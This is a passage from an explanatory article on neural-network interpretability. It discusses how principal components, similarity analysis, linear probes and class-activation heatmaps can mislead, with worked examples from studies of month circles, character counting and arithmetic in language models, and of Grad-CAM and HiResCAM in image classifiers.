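The result is the same wave multiplied by λₖ = 1 + cos(2πk/12). The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, so most components come in pairs. The wave with k = 0 is constant, and subtracting the average removes it. The eigenvalues of the other components add up to 10:

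| Cycles per year | Number of components | λ of each | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.87 | 37% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 30% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.13 | 3% |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The top two components are the cosine and sine with one cycle per year. Plotting one against the other puts the months on a perfect circle in calendar order, but these components account for only 37% of the variance. The next pair accounts for 30%, and plotting it puts January and July on the same point.

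The circle also distorts the distances between months. Two vectors of length 1 with similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart, so January is the same distance, 1.41, from March and July. On the circle, July is twice as far from January as March is. The long distances on the plot result entirely from chains of neighbouring months.

This derivation is not specific to months or networks. Dyer and Kording discuss a study by Shinn, which showed that data that change smoothly over time or space can have wave-like principal components even if nothing in the data oscillates. Plotting one wave against another gives a smooth arc, loop or figure of eight. Even a long random walk in a space with very many dimensions gives an arc when its first two components are plotted. Its k-th component accounts for about 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first two account for about 76%.

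### Shapes that come from word statistics

Karkada and colleagues argue that real language models arrange the months in a circle for nearly the same reason. Their theory starts with how often words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their overall probabilities. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

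Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

An entry is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. The main assumption, translation symmetry, is that the entry for two months depends only on the gap between them, so January and March have the same entry as June and August. This is close to true in Wikipedia, where the relation weakens roughly exponentially as the gap grows.

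Karkada and colleagues used this assumption to derive the shapes the vectors should form. Months should form a circle, while years should form an open curve because they do not repeat. Faster waves account for less of the variance, so a plot of the top two components should show a simple loop or arc, and ripples should appear only in plots with more components.

The theory also explains why linear probes can read coordinates so well. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For positions x between −1 and 1,

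x = (2/π)·[sin(πx) − ½·sin(2πx) + ⅓·sin(3πx) − …]

The first wave alone predicts x with an R² of 0.61, and the first five together reach 0.89. A network can therefore produce high scores for dates or longitudes, such as those behind the world map, without having an axis devoted to time or longitude.

These predictions matched word embeddings that Karkada and colleagues trained on Wikipedia and activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. The theory predicted the form and relative size of the components better than their absolute size. The US states are not evenly spaced, so the researchers had to calculate the predicted patterns for them numerically, and the agreement was only qualitative.

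Some of the mismatches have clear causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, probably because so many articles discuss those few years. In the word embeddings, "May" lies off the circle because the word has other meanings, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the components. Gemma's vectors, unlike static embeddings, depend on context, and given the sentence "The month of the year is May", the vector for "May" moved towards the circle from layer to layer. For the US states, however, Gemma's largest component mostly separated names with two tokens, such as "New York", from the others. The largest difference between the states in Gemma's activations was therefore about spelling and not geography, and the researchers left that component out of their figure.

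The circle does not depend on months appearing together. To mimic a text in which no sentence mentions two months, Karkada and colleagues set every entry of M for a pair of months to zero. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. The information came from other seasonal words. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Changing the 144 entries for pairs of months has little effect on the leading eigenvectors when many other words follow the same yearly pattern.

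This account of how word embeddings acquire a circle is convincing. The proofs cover only word embeddings, so for Gemma the evidence is that the shapes match. Even so, the account makes a circle of months weak evidence that a language model has learned more than which words go together. It leaves open whether the model uses the circle. A model could inherit the circle from its training text and then use it to work out which month comes five months after November, or it could find the answer another way. Karkada and colleagues did not change any activations to find out. They cite other experiments as evidence that models use such shapes, including one on a curve that tracks the number of characters in a line.

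### Comparing the matrices of two systems

Two networks, or a network and a brain, have different units, so researchers cannot compare their activation vectors number by number. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares their similarity matrices instead. The researcher presents the same inputs to both systems, calculates the distance between every pair of responses within each system, and correlates the two sets of distances. A high correlation means that inputs with similar responses in one system tend to have similar responses in the other.

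The two systems may still rely on different features. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical system that responds only to how objects reflect light and another that responds only to their shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from them in both. If the distances for balloon–bulb, balloon–dog and bulb–dog are 1, 9 and 8 in the first system and 2, 10 and 9 in the second, the correlation between the two sets of distances is exactly 1. Adding a matt paper lantern would reveal the difference, because it is close to a balloon in shape but not in shininess.

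Dujmović and colleagues produced such a match in real networks. They trained one copy of VGG-16 on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and other copies on the same photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. The copies trained with the pixel relied on it completely, classifying images perfectly when it was present and with near-chance accuracy when it was absent. In one version, the researchers chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the ordinary network. The RSA score between that version and the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. Other pixel arrangements gave much lower scores.

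They found a similar result with recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. Networks that relied on a small added patch matched the cortex as well as networks trained on ordinary images did, as long as the patch positions followed the distances in the recordings.

The researchers chose the positions to produce a match, so these experiments show that a misleading score is possible but not how often one occurs. Dujmović and colleagues respond that ordinary image collections have a similar problem. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble airplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a system that relies on shape and one that relies on texture could produce similar matrices. This is a reasonable worry about any comparison that uses a few broad categories, and a reason to test images in which shape, colour and texture vary independently.

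### Features that are important but hard to see

Plots and similarity matrices can also fail to show features that a network uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to compute two yes/no features of a string of binary inputs. The easy feature needs only a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one requires a highly nonlinear calculation. The network learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs, using a linear readout from its last hidden layer for each. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one only about 5%. The top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and no clear trace of the hard one.

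A feature can have little variance and still be important because later weights can amplify it. Suppose one unit is either −3 or 3 and another is either −1 or 1, with each value equally common. If the next layer multiplies the first unit by 1 and the second by 3, both have equally large effects on the output. But the first has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, so the first accounts for 90% of the total variance.

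RSA is affected too. By this measure, a network that had learned both tasks looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy task and very different from one that had learned only the hard task. Networks that had learned the same hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks that had learned only easy tasks.

Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature, such as an exclusive-or, in several ways that discard different information. This spreads the feature over more directions and makes it look different in different networks. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks.

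This bias has no simple correction. Cosine similarity gave much the same bias as measures that depend more directly on variance. Ignoring variance would give noise as much weight as the features, and in this small network all but two dimensions of the layer must be irrelevant to the output. Changing activations can establish that a feature matters, but researchers usually use plots and similar analyses to decide what to change. Lampinen and colleagues suggest starting from a complete description of the network's behaviour. If a network answers two questions correctly and a plot of its activations shows only one of the answers, the plot is incomplete. However, nobody has a complete description of a language model's behaviour.

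### Checking a visible shape

A useful first check is to compare the share of variance the plot captures with the share it would capture if the vectors were unrelated. Twelve equidistant points vary equally in 11 directions, so any two components capture 2/11 of the variance, or 18%. The circle of months captures 37%, about twice as much. This baseline is far too low for data that change smoothly, since the first two components of even a random walk capture 76%.

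Other projections can reveal what the first one hid. With principal components, one can simply plot further pairs. With t-SNE, Wattenberg and colleagues advise trying several perplexities, and some data also need repeated runs. When they plotted points along a closed knot five times at a perplexity of 2, the result was a circle twice and a broken curve three times. Agreement between runs does not establish how separate the clusters are, though, so one should measure that in activation space. The silhouette score of a point is

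(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. For the two datasets with identical t-SNE plots, the score is 0.5 when the squared distances are 1 and 4, and about 0.0015 when they are 1,001 and 1,004.

To see what shapes can arise without any relation between the units, a researcher can shuffle each unit's activations separately across the inputs and draw the plot again. Shuffling whole vectors would be useless because it would only relabel the same points. When the inputs have a natural order, as years do, separate shuffling is too weak a test because it also destroys the smoothness of the activations along that order. Artificial data that are equally smooth but otherwise random make a better comparison.

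The shape should also reappear in data that weren't used to find it. For the months, one could calculate the components from half of the sentences and use them to plot the other half. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) makes reproducibility part of its definition of a neural manifold, and uses "subspace" for the set of axes that a method like principal components produces. But splitting the data at random cannot expose a confound that is present in all of it. In the experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, the match between the two networks disappeared only on images without the added pixel, so it would have held up in any random half of the images that had the pixel.

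## Reading a quantity

A network could represent a number in many forms, such as a position on a line, an angle on a circle, a set of digits or a few overlapping ranges. A probe's correct predictions do not show which of these forms it uses.

### A line inside a curve

Suppose three units hold a quantity t as the point

(t, cos t, sin t)

As t grows, the point moves up a helix. A linear probe with weights (1, 0, 0) recovers t exactly. But if the next layer reads only the second and third units, for example to compute the direction of a clock hand, it can't distinguish t from t + 2π. The number line that the probe found is then unused, like the north–south position in the toy network of towns.

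The probe could do well even if the first unit were missing. As t goes from 0 to π, cos t falls steadily from 1 to −1, and the best straight-line prediction of t from cos t has an R² of 96/π⁴, or 0.986. A linear probe therefore scores almost as well on a half circle as on a number line. Over a full turn, the cosine and sine together give an R² of only 0.61, so the score depends heavily on the range of t.

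### Counting characters in a line

The best-studied example of a quantity inside a language model comes from text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings. To predict where each line ends, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, although its input tokens carry no information about their length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

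In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model predicts a line break. If the next word is "tin" instead, it fits, and the model predicts that word.

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this does not mean the model represents the count along a single line. A linear probe on the half circle above would score about the same, even though the half circle contains no number line.

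They had found a different form in sparse features, which a second network learns from the activations without labels. Ten of these features tracked the character count. Each was active over a limited range, such as about 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider at higher counts. At most counts, two features were active at once. The features divide up the count much as place cells divide up a track.

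Next, they averaged the layer 2 activations at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. The curve also has ripples, which arise when many distinct points have to fit into few dimensions, as the waves did for the months. Single tokens are noisier than the averages, and classifiers trained to pick the exact count from one token's activations had a typical error of about 5 characters.

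The curved form is useful for detecting the end of a line. The tokens for line breaks carry a similar curve for the width of the line that just ended, and the model has to compare the two. It does this with attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that decide which earlier tokens to draw on. A head calculates one vector from the current token and one from each earlier token, and attends most where their dot product is highest. If both quantities were plain numbers, the product of count i and width k would simply grow with each of them and would have no peak where they match. On a circle, let e(t) = (cos t, sin t), and let the head rotate the count by a small angle ε. The dot product is then

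e(k) · e(i + ε) = cos(k − i − ε)

which is highest when the width exceeds the count by exactly ε. In the toy helix, only the last two coordinates could do this job.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the curves in this way. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Multiplying them by one such head's weights brings the similarity close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

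A single head's output is about the same with 5 characters left on the line as with 17, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. The sum of their outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

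To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers first set the activations in its subspace to zero at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers then subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for a different one. Making this substitution only within the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

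These two tests show that the subspace holds a count the model uses. But they changed all six dimensions together, so the argument that the curve's shape matters depends mostly on evidence from the attention heads.

Some of those heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, also attend to the string "@@", which marks sections in records of code changes. As a further test, Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length. The heads attended partly to it, and the model stopped predicting a line break. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, but a few, mainly from code, disrupted the prediction badly. Strings that received more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because line lengths alone give no reason to expect "@@"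 to matter.

Gurnee and colleagues also report that they began with probing and patching and made almost no progress. They had trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They had not thought to separate the two, and had not expected the model to represent the width only at line breaks. Their first probes also assumed that the representation was a straight line. Someone who stopped there could easily have concluded that the model does not keep count.

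### Training a model towards the shape

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for the same structure in Llama-3.1-8B. Their best linear probe for the character count, at layer 5, had an R² of 0.86. Three principal components captured 96.8% of the variance among the averages for each count, and the averages seemed to follow a helix. At a line width of 150, removing these three components raised the typical line-break error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, whereas removing three random dimensions had no effect.

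They compared the activations with an ideal helix,

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), v/T)

where v is the character count and T, the number of characters per turn, is 155. This is the toy curve with its axes rescaled. Over counts from 20 to 150, it explained 69% of the variance of individual tokens in the three dimensions that Todd and colleagues had fitted with probes.

Calling this curve a helix goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Counts from 20 to 150 cover only 84% of one turn, so the data do not show the curve repeating. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300, the fit fell to 0.18 because the activations did not make a second turn. Within the original range, many other bent curves would probably fit about as well.

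They then tested whether bringing the shape closer to an ideal helix would improve the model. They added a small set of trainable weights to the first six layers and trained them to move the average activation for each count to its place on that helix. This training never used the model's predictions, but it raised the fit from 0.69 to 0.93 and cut the average line-break error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning on the text itself cut the error further, to 4.6 characters, but raised the fit only to 0.73.

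Todd and colleagues regard the improvement as support for the earlier accounts of how models count. It supports the idea that the count matters, but it is weak evidence for the helix. Training the activations to give the correct count along a single straight direction reduced the error nearly as much, to 7.9. Copying the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced it only to 12.9, so most of the benefit must come from elsewhere in the activations.

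The model may not rely mainly on the three probe directions. Removing them had little effect at widths up to 150, unlike removing the three principal components. When Todd and colleagues trained towards an ideal helix within those principal components, the error fell only from 13.5 to 13.2.

### Helices and digits in arithmetic

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes similar curves for the numbers in sums, based on three models adding numbers from 0 to 99. It models the activation for a number *a* as a weighted combination of nine functions, namely *a* itself and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period-10 pair gives the last digit, the period-2 pair separates odd from even, and the period-100 pair gives the approximate size.

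In this scheme, adding a number means rotating around each circle. On the circle with period 10, the number 18 is at eight tenths of a turn. Adding 7 moves it another seven tenths, to one and a half turns, the same position as every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the answer is at 25 hundredths of a turn, and the two positions together identify 25.

To test the fit, they ran a model on one sum and replaced the activation for its first number with a reconstruction of the activation for another. They then measured how much this raised the model's score for the answer to the second sum. They made the same measurement with the full activation, with nine principal components, with the circles alone and with a polynomial in a. For GPT-J, an open model, the table gives each method's effect at its best layer as a share of the full activation's effect:

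| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |

For addition, the circles alone do nearly as well as the helix, so the straight coordinate adds little, even though a linear probe for the number would find it first. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. For multiplication and division, the principal components do better than the helix, which suggests that these tasks use structure the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step that combines two helices into a third. The helix for the answer had a smaller effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

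*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) had proposed instead that models represent each decimal digit on its own circle. The proposal started from the errors that models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as would happen if it got a single digit wrong. If the model stored the total as a position on a line, its errors should usually have been small.

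Probes trained to place each digit of a number on a circle read all the digits correctly for 91% of new numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for digits in most other bases rarely got above 20%, and probes that placed the whole number on a single circle were right less than 1% of the time. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar circular layout in deeper layers and finds that linear probes did poorly on three-digit arithmetic.

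Levy and Geva then edited one digit by moving it to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The output was exactly right in 10–15% of cases and close in about half. An equivalent edit along a straight line was exactly right less than 1% of the time. They acknowledge that the model may also represent the number in other, redundant forms.

The two accounts overlap. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves describe decimal digits as a kind of helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on. The circle for the last digit is identical to the circle with period 10. The circle for the tens digit differs from the circle with period 100 only in that positions on it change in jumps. The numbers from 30 to 39 all sit at 0.30 of a turn on the tens-digit circle, but run from 0.30 to 0.39 of a turn on the period-100 circle.

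A probe can hardly tell these apart. If the network holds only the smooth circle, the best-fitting digit probe will rotate it back by the average difference, 0.045 of a turn. The numbers from 30 to 39 then lie between 0.255 and 0.345, so all ten round to 0.3. Without noise, the probe would read every tens digit correctly even though the network has no digit circle.

The errors and the edits also do not show whether the model uses a smooth circle or a digit circle. If the circle with period 10 is right and the larger one is slightly off, the model will answer 35 or 15 instead of 25, which looks like a misread digit. On both accounts, half a turn adds 50 to a two-digit number or subtracts 50 from it. A better test would compare the step from 38 to 39 with the step from 39 to 40. On a smooth circle the two steps are the same size, while on a digit circle the first is zero and the second is a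 tenth of a turn.

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose their periods partly because the frequency spectrum of GPT-J's activations, which measures how strongly a pattern repeats every T numbers, has strong peaks at T = 2, 5 and 10. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found that such peaks are poor evidence for a number code. They saw the peaks in every language model they examined, in static embeddings, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in text. Round numbers are common, so anything that reflects these counts will have a pattern that repeats every ten numbers.

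Researchers trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its input vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored at chance, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

To see how this can happen, write a number as n = r + 10m, where r is its last digit, and suppose its vector is

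e(n) = A·r + B·m

The size of A determines how far apart the average vectors for each last digit are, and therefore how strong the pattern that repeats every ten is. B spreads out the vectors for numbers that share a last digit. If B is large enough, the ten groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them, but the repeating pattern is just as strong. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the original frequencies. The peaks remained, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

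### Telling descriptions apart

Some descriptions of the same activations are compatible. Gurnee and colleagues describe the character count as ten features, a curve, a six-dimensional subspace and 150 classifiers, and treat these as views of one object. The features were easier to find because they required no guess about what to look for. The curve gave a simpler account of the attention heads. Choosing between such views is mostly a matter of convenience. Other descriptions lead to different predictions about what the network will do after a change, and experiments can decide between those.

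For example, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does the addition with the same circles of period 2, 5 and 10 that it uses for ordinary sums, rather than moving half a turn round the circle of twelve months.

On a circle of twelve, sums of 3 and 15 are the same point, because both mean March. To test whether the model distinguishes such sums, Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activations that carries the answer in a question about months and patched it into an ordinary addition. Different sums produced different numbers, even when they stood for the same month. The model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never gave a month. When they patched in the other direction, from "6+8="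 into a question about months, the model answered February.

Probes still detected the circle of months at the input month's token throughout the network, but at the final token, where the model computes the answer, they did not detect it reliably until layers 22 to 25. The addition happens earlier, around layer 18. There, 28 units, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP, do most of the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other units in that MLP cut it only to 86%.

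This answers the question that the word statistics left open, at least for one model and one kind of problem. Llama represents the months in a circle but does not use that circle for this addition. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns 14 back into February, or questions that require counting backwards.

Todd and colleagues also tried their training method on this task, with clearer results than for line breaks. They trained on sums up to 24 and tested on sums up to 96, where the original model was right 36.3% of the time. Moving the activations for the input month and the offset towards ideal circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20 raised this to 73.3%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. The results for both methods come from the best of many settings. When they chose the settings on a separate range of sums, both reached 62.8%.

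The shape seems to matter here. Spacing the values evenly along a line gave 60.5%, circles in random directions gave 28.4%, and assigning the values to the wrong places on the right circles gave 10.2%. But once again, copying the improved circles into the original model did almost nothing. Training on the two inputs had also produced a clearer representation of their sum, outside the circles that Todd and colleagues had targeted, and most of the improvement came from that representation.

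A network can even arrange a quantity neatly and make almost no use of it. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, gave models sentences in which the time from January to March is the same as the time from May to a month the model has to supply. The model could add the gap between January and March to May, or add the gap between January and May to March. They isolated the part of the activations that depends on a pair of months jointly by averaging over the third month and subtracting what each month contributes alone:

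h(A, B) = average over C − overall average − h(A) − h(B)

In Llama-3.1-8B, this part was organised by the gap between the months for all three pairs. Removing the part for the first two months, January and March, at around layer 15 sharply reduced the model's accuracy. Removing the part for either of the other pairs barely changed it, so the model seems to rely on the gap between January and March. Control prompts suggested that this arrangement arises because two months occur in the same text, whether or not the task requires comparing them.

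## Heatmaps laid over an image

A heatmap laid over a photograph is probably the most familiar kind of activation map. It colours the parts of the image that supposedly led a network to its answer, such as a dog's head when the answer is "dog". Unlike an image synthesised to excite a unit, it concerns one photograph. It needs no probe and no choice of axes, because its layout comes from the network's own grid. But a heatmap can mislead, because the network may not have used the bright cells, or because a cell may not correspond to the pixels beneath it.

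### From a grid of activations to a heatmap

The feature maps of a convolutional network keep the layout of the image, but their grid becomes coarser in later layers. VGG-16, for example, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, and its last convolutional layer produces hundreds of feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. In an overlay, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels.

One feature map shows where one filter responded, but not whether the response counted for or against a class. Class activation mapping (CAM) combines the feature maps to show this. It applies to networks that end by averaging each feature map into a single number and taking a weighted sum of those averages. Let A_f(i, j) be the activation of filter f at row i and column j, N the number of cells, and w_f the filter's weight for the class. Apart from a constant, the class score is

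score = Σ_f w_f · [(1/N) Σ_ij A_f(i, j)] = (1/N) Σ_ij [Σ_f w_f · A_f(i, j)]

The two expressions are the same sum in different orders. The last bracket gives one number for each cell, and CAM plots these numbers. They average to the score, so the heatmap shows exactly how much each cell contributed to it.

Other networks don't have a single weight for each filter. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore used an average slope instead:

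α_f = (1/N) Σ_ij ∂score/∂A_f(i, j)

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ_f α_f · A_f(i, j))

The slope ∂score/∂A_f(i, j) measures how quickly the class score changes with the activation in one cell. Taking the maximum with zero hides cells that count against the class. The method works for almost any convolutional network, including ones that write captions or answer questions about images. In user studies, the heatmaps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

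Software usually rescales the heatmap's values so that the hottest cell is 1, then stretches the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph. The heatmap for an unlikely class can therefore have as bright a hot spot as the heatmap for a confident answer, and the smooth outlines come from the stretching, not from the network.

### One weight for the whole grid

Anyone who lays this heatmap over a photograph assumes that the cell at row i and column j represents the corresponding part of the image. Grad-CAM also assumes that the network gives a filter's activation the same weight wherever it occurs.

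The assumption about weights can fail with one filter and two cells. Suppose the activation is 1 in the top cell and 3 in the bottom cell, and the classifier multiplies them by 2 and 0:

score = 2·1 + 0·3 = 2

The whole score comes from the top cell. Grad-CAM averages the two weights to get 1, so the heat is 1 at the top and 3 at the bottom, even though the bottom cell contributes nothing to the score. If the classifier's weights were swapped, the whole score would come from the bottom cell, but the heatmap would be the same.

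Multiplying each activation by its own slope gives the correct values, 2 and 0. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, call this method HiResCAM:

heat(i, j) = Σ_f ∂score/∂A_f(i, j) · A_f(i, j)

If a network's convolutional layers lead into a single fully connected layer, these values add up to the class score, apart from a constant. If the network also averages each feature map before that layer, the slope is w_f/N in every cell, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same heatmap after rescaling. ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) have this design. VGG-16 ends in several fully connected layers, so neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM comes with a guarantee there.

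Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step. They showed crowd workers pairs of heatmaps from the ResNet without naming the methods. For most classes, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of judgements favoured Grad-CAM on focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's heatmaps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines, although only HiResCAM matched the network's arithmetic.

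Draelos and Carin conclude that an explanation should not be judged by how much it overlaps with the object. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, its heatmap should highlight the tracks, and a method that highlighted the train would hide the problem. They also report that the distance between HiResCAM's heatmap and the locations the network used was always zero. This adds nothing to their proof, because they defined those locations by the same cell-by-cell products that HiResCAM uses.

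### A network that cannot see part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested heatmaps on a network for which part of the correct heatmap is known. They trained a classifier similar to VGG-16 but fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of cells to the next layer. The top five rows still receive information from some way below them, so only the lowest 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels (24%) cannot affect the output. The network's top five guesses included the right class for 87.0% of test images, compared with 90.4% for the same design with no weights fixed at zero.

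They then made 100 images by joining photographs of two animals of the same kind, one above the other, and another 100 with an image generator. In both sets, one animal was mostly in the unseen strip, where any heat is an error. They measured the error as

‖heat in the strip‖ / ‖heat in the whole image‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. An evenly coloured heatmap would score √0.24, or 0.49.

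| Method | What determines the weights | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average slope | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average slope, adjusted for activation | 0.238 | 0.228 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Slopes and higher derivatives | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Score-CAM | Class score when the feature map masks the image | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in class score without the feature map | 0.210 | 0.208 |
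| Opti-CAM | Search for the mask with the highest class score | 0.327 | 0.320 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main principal component of the activations | 0.517 | 0.558 |
| HiResCAM | A separate slope for every cell | 0.000 | 0.000 |

These scores are ratios of norms, so Grad-CAM's 0.227 corresponds to only about 5% of the squared heat, but that can be enough to highlight an animal the network could not use. Eigen-CAM did worse than an evenly coloured heatmap. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure changes in the output, but they make the same kind of error because they apply one weight to a whole feature map.

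Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the problem does not depend on training. In a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected heat is positive wherever the image isn't blank, even in the half of the image that the network cannot use.

HiResCAM put no heat in the strip, but it also left the bottom 61% of the image blank, even though the network can use the pixels in more than half of that area. The heatmap correctly showed that the network ignored the lower cells, but misleadingly suggested that it ignored all the pixels there too.

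### How much of the image a cell covers

A cell's receptive field is the area of the image that can affect it. With filters three cells wide, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide in the first layer and 5 in the second. Each time the network halves its grid, each later layer widens the field by twice as much as before. By the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the receptive field is 196 pixels wide, although the overlay shows the cell as a square 16 pixels wide. The fifth row of cells covers pixel rows 65 to 80 in the overlay, but its receptive field extends down to row 170, just above the unseen strip.

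Some pixels in a receptive field may have little influence. To find the most influential ones, Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, picked a cell in a 7-by-7 grid, adjusted the image step by step to push the cell's activations towards zero, and recorded which pixels changed most. In a ResNet-101 given a photograph of a bear, some cells depended mainly on a small part, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on large areas of the body and background. In deep face-recognition networks, cells at the top of the grid depended on the centre of the face.

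This is direct evidence against the overlay's assumption about position, and it applies even when the weights are exactly right. But Zhang and Günther show it only for individual images, so it isn't clear how often a cell's main source lies far from its place in the overlay.

They also used their method to make heatmaps for whole classes. Removing the method's top 10% of pixels hurt classification more than removing Grad-CAM's top 10%, with scores of 0.43 and 0.27 on their measure of damage. When they removed half of the pixels, Grad-CAM did slightly better.

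### Randomisation checks

A convincing heatmap may not depend on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing the network's weights with random ones, either all at once or one layer at a time, and redrawing the heatmap. Its other check, described in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), compares the heatmap with one from a network trained on shuffled labels. If the heatmap hardly changes in these checks, it cannot help explain what the network learned.

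Guided backpropagation, a method that traces the output back to individual pixels, failed these checks. Its maps can still look convincing, partly because the method recovers some of the input image. Grad-CAM passed, but it also highlighted the unseen strip. Passing is weak evidence that the heat is in the right place, because the checks only test whether the heat depends on the weights.

Failing a sanity check is not conclusive either, because the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained networks to classify only one of them. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed too. Its heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of an untrained network. Tasks like this are more informative than the original checks because the researcher knows which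 object should be highlighted.

### Background patches in vision transformers

Besides its patch tokens, a vision transformer usually has a class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole image. A common heatmap shows how much attention the class token gives each patch token in the last layer. But by then the patch tokens have exchanged information through many layers, and some may contain little about their own squares of the image.

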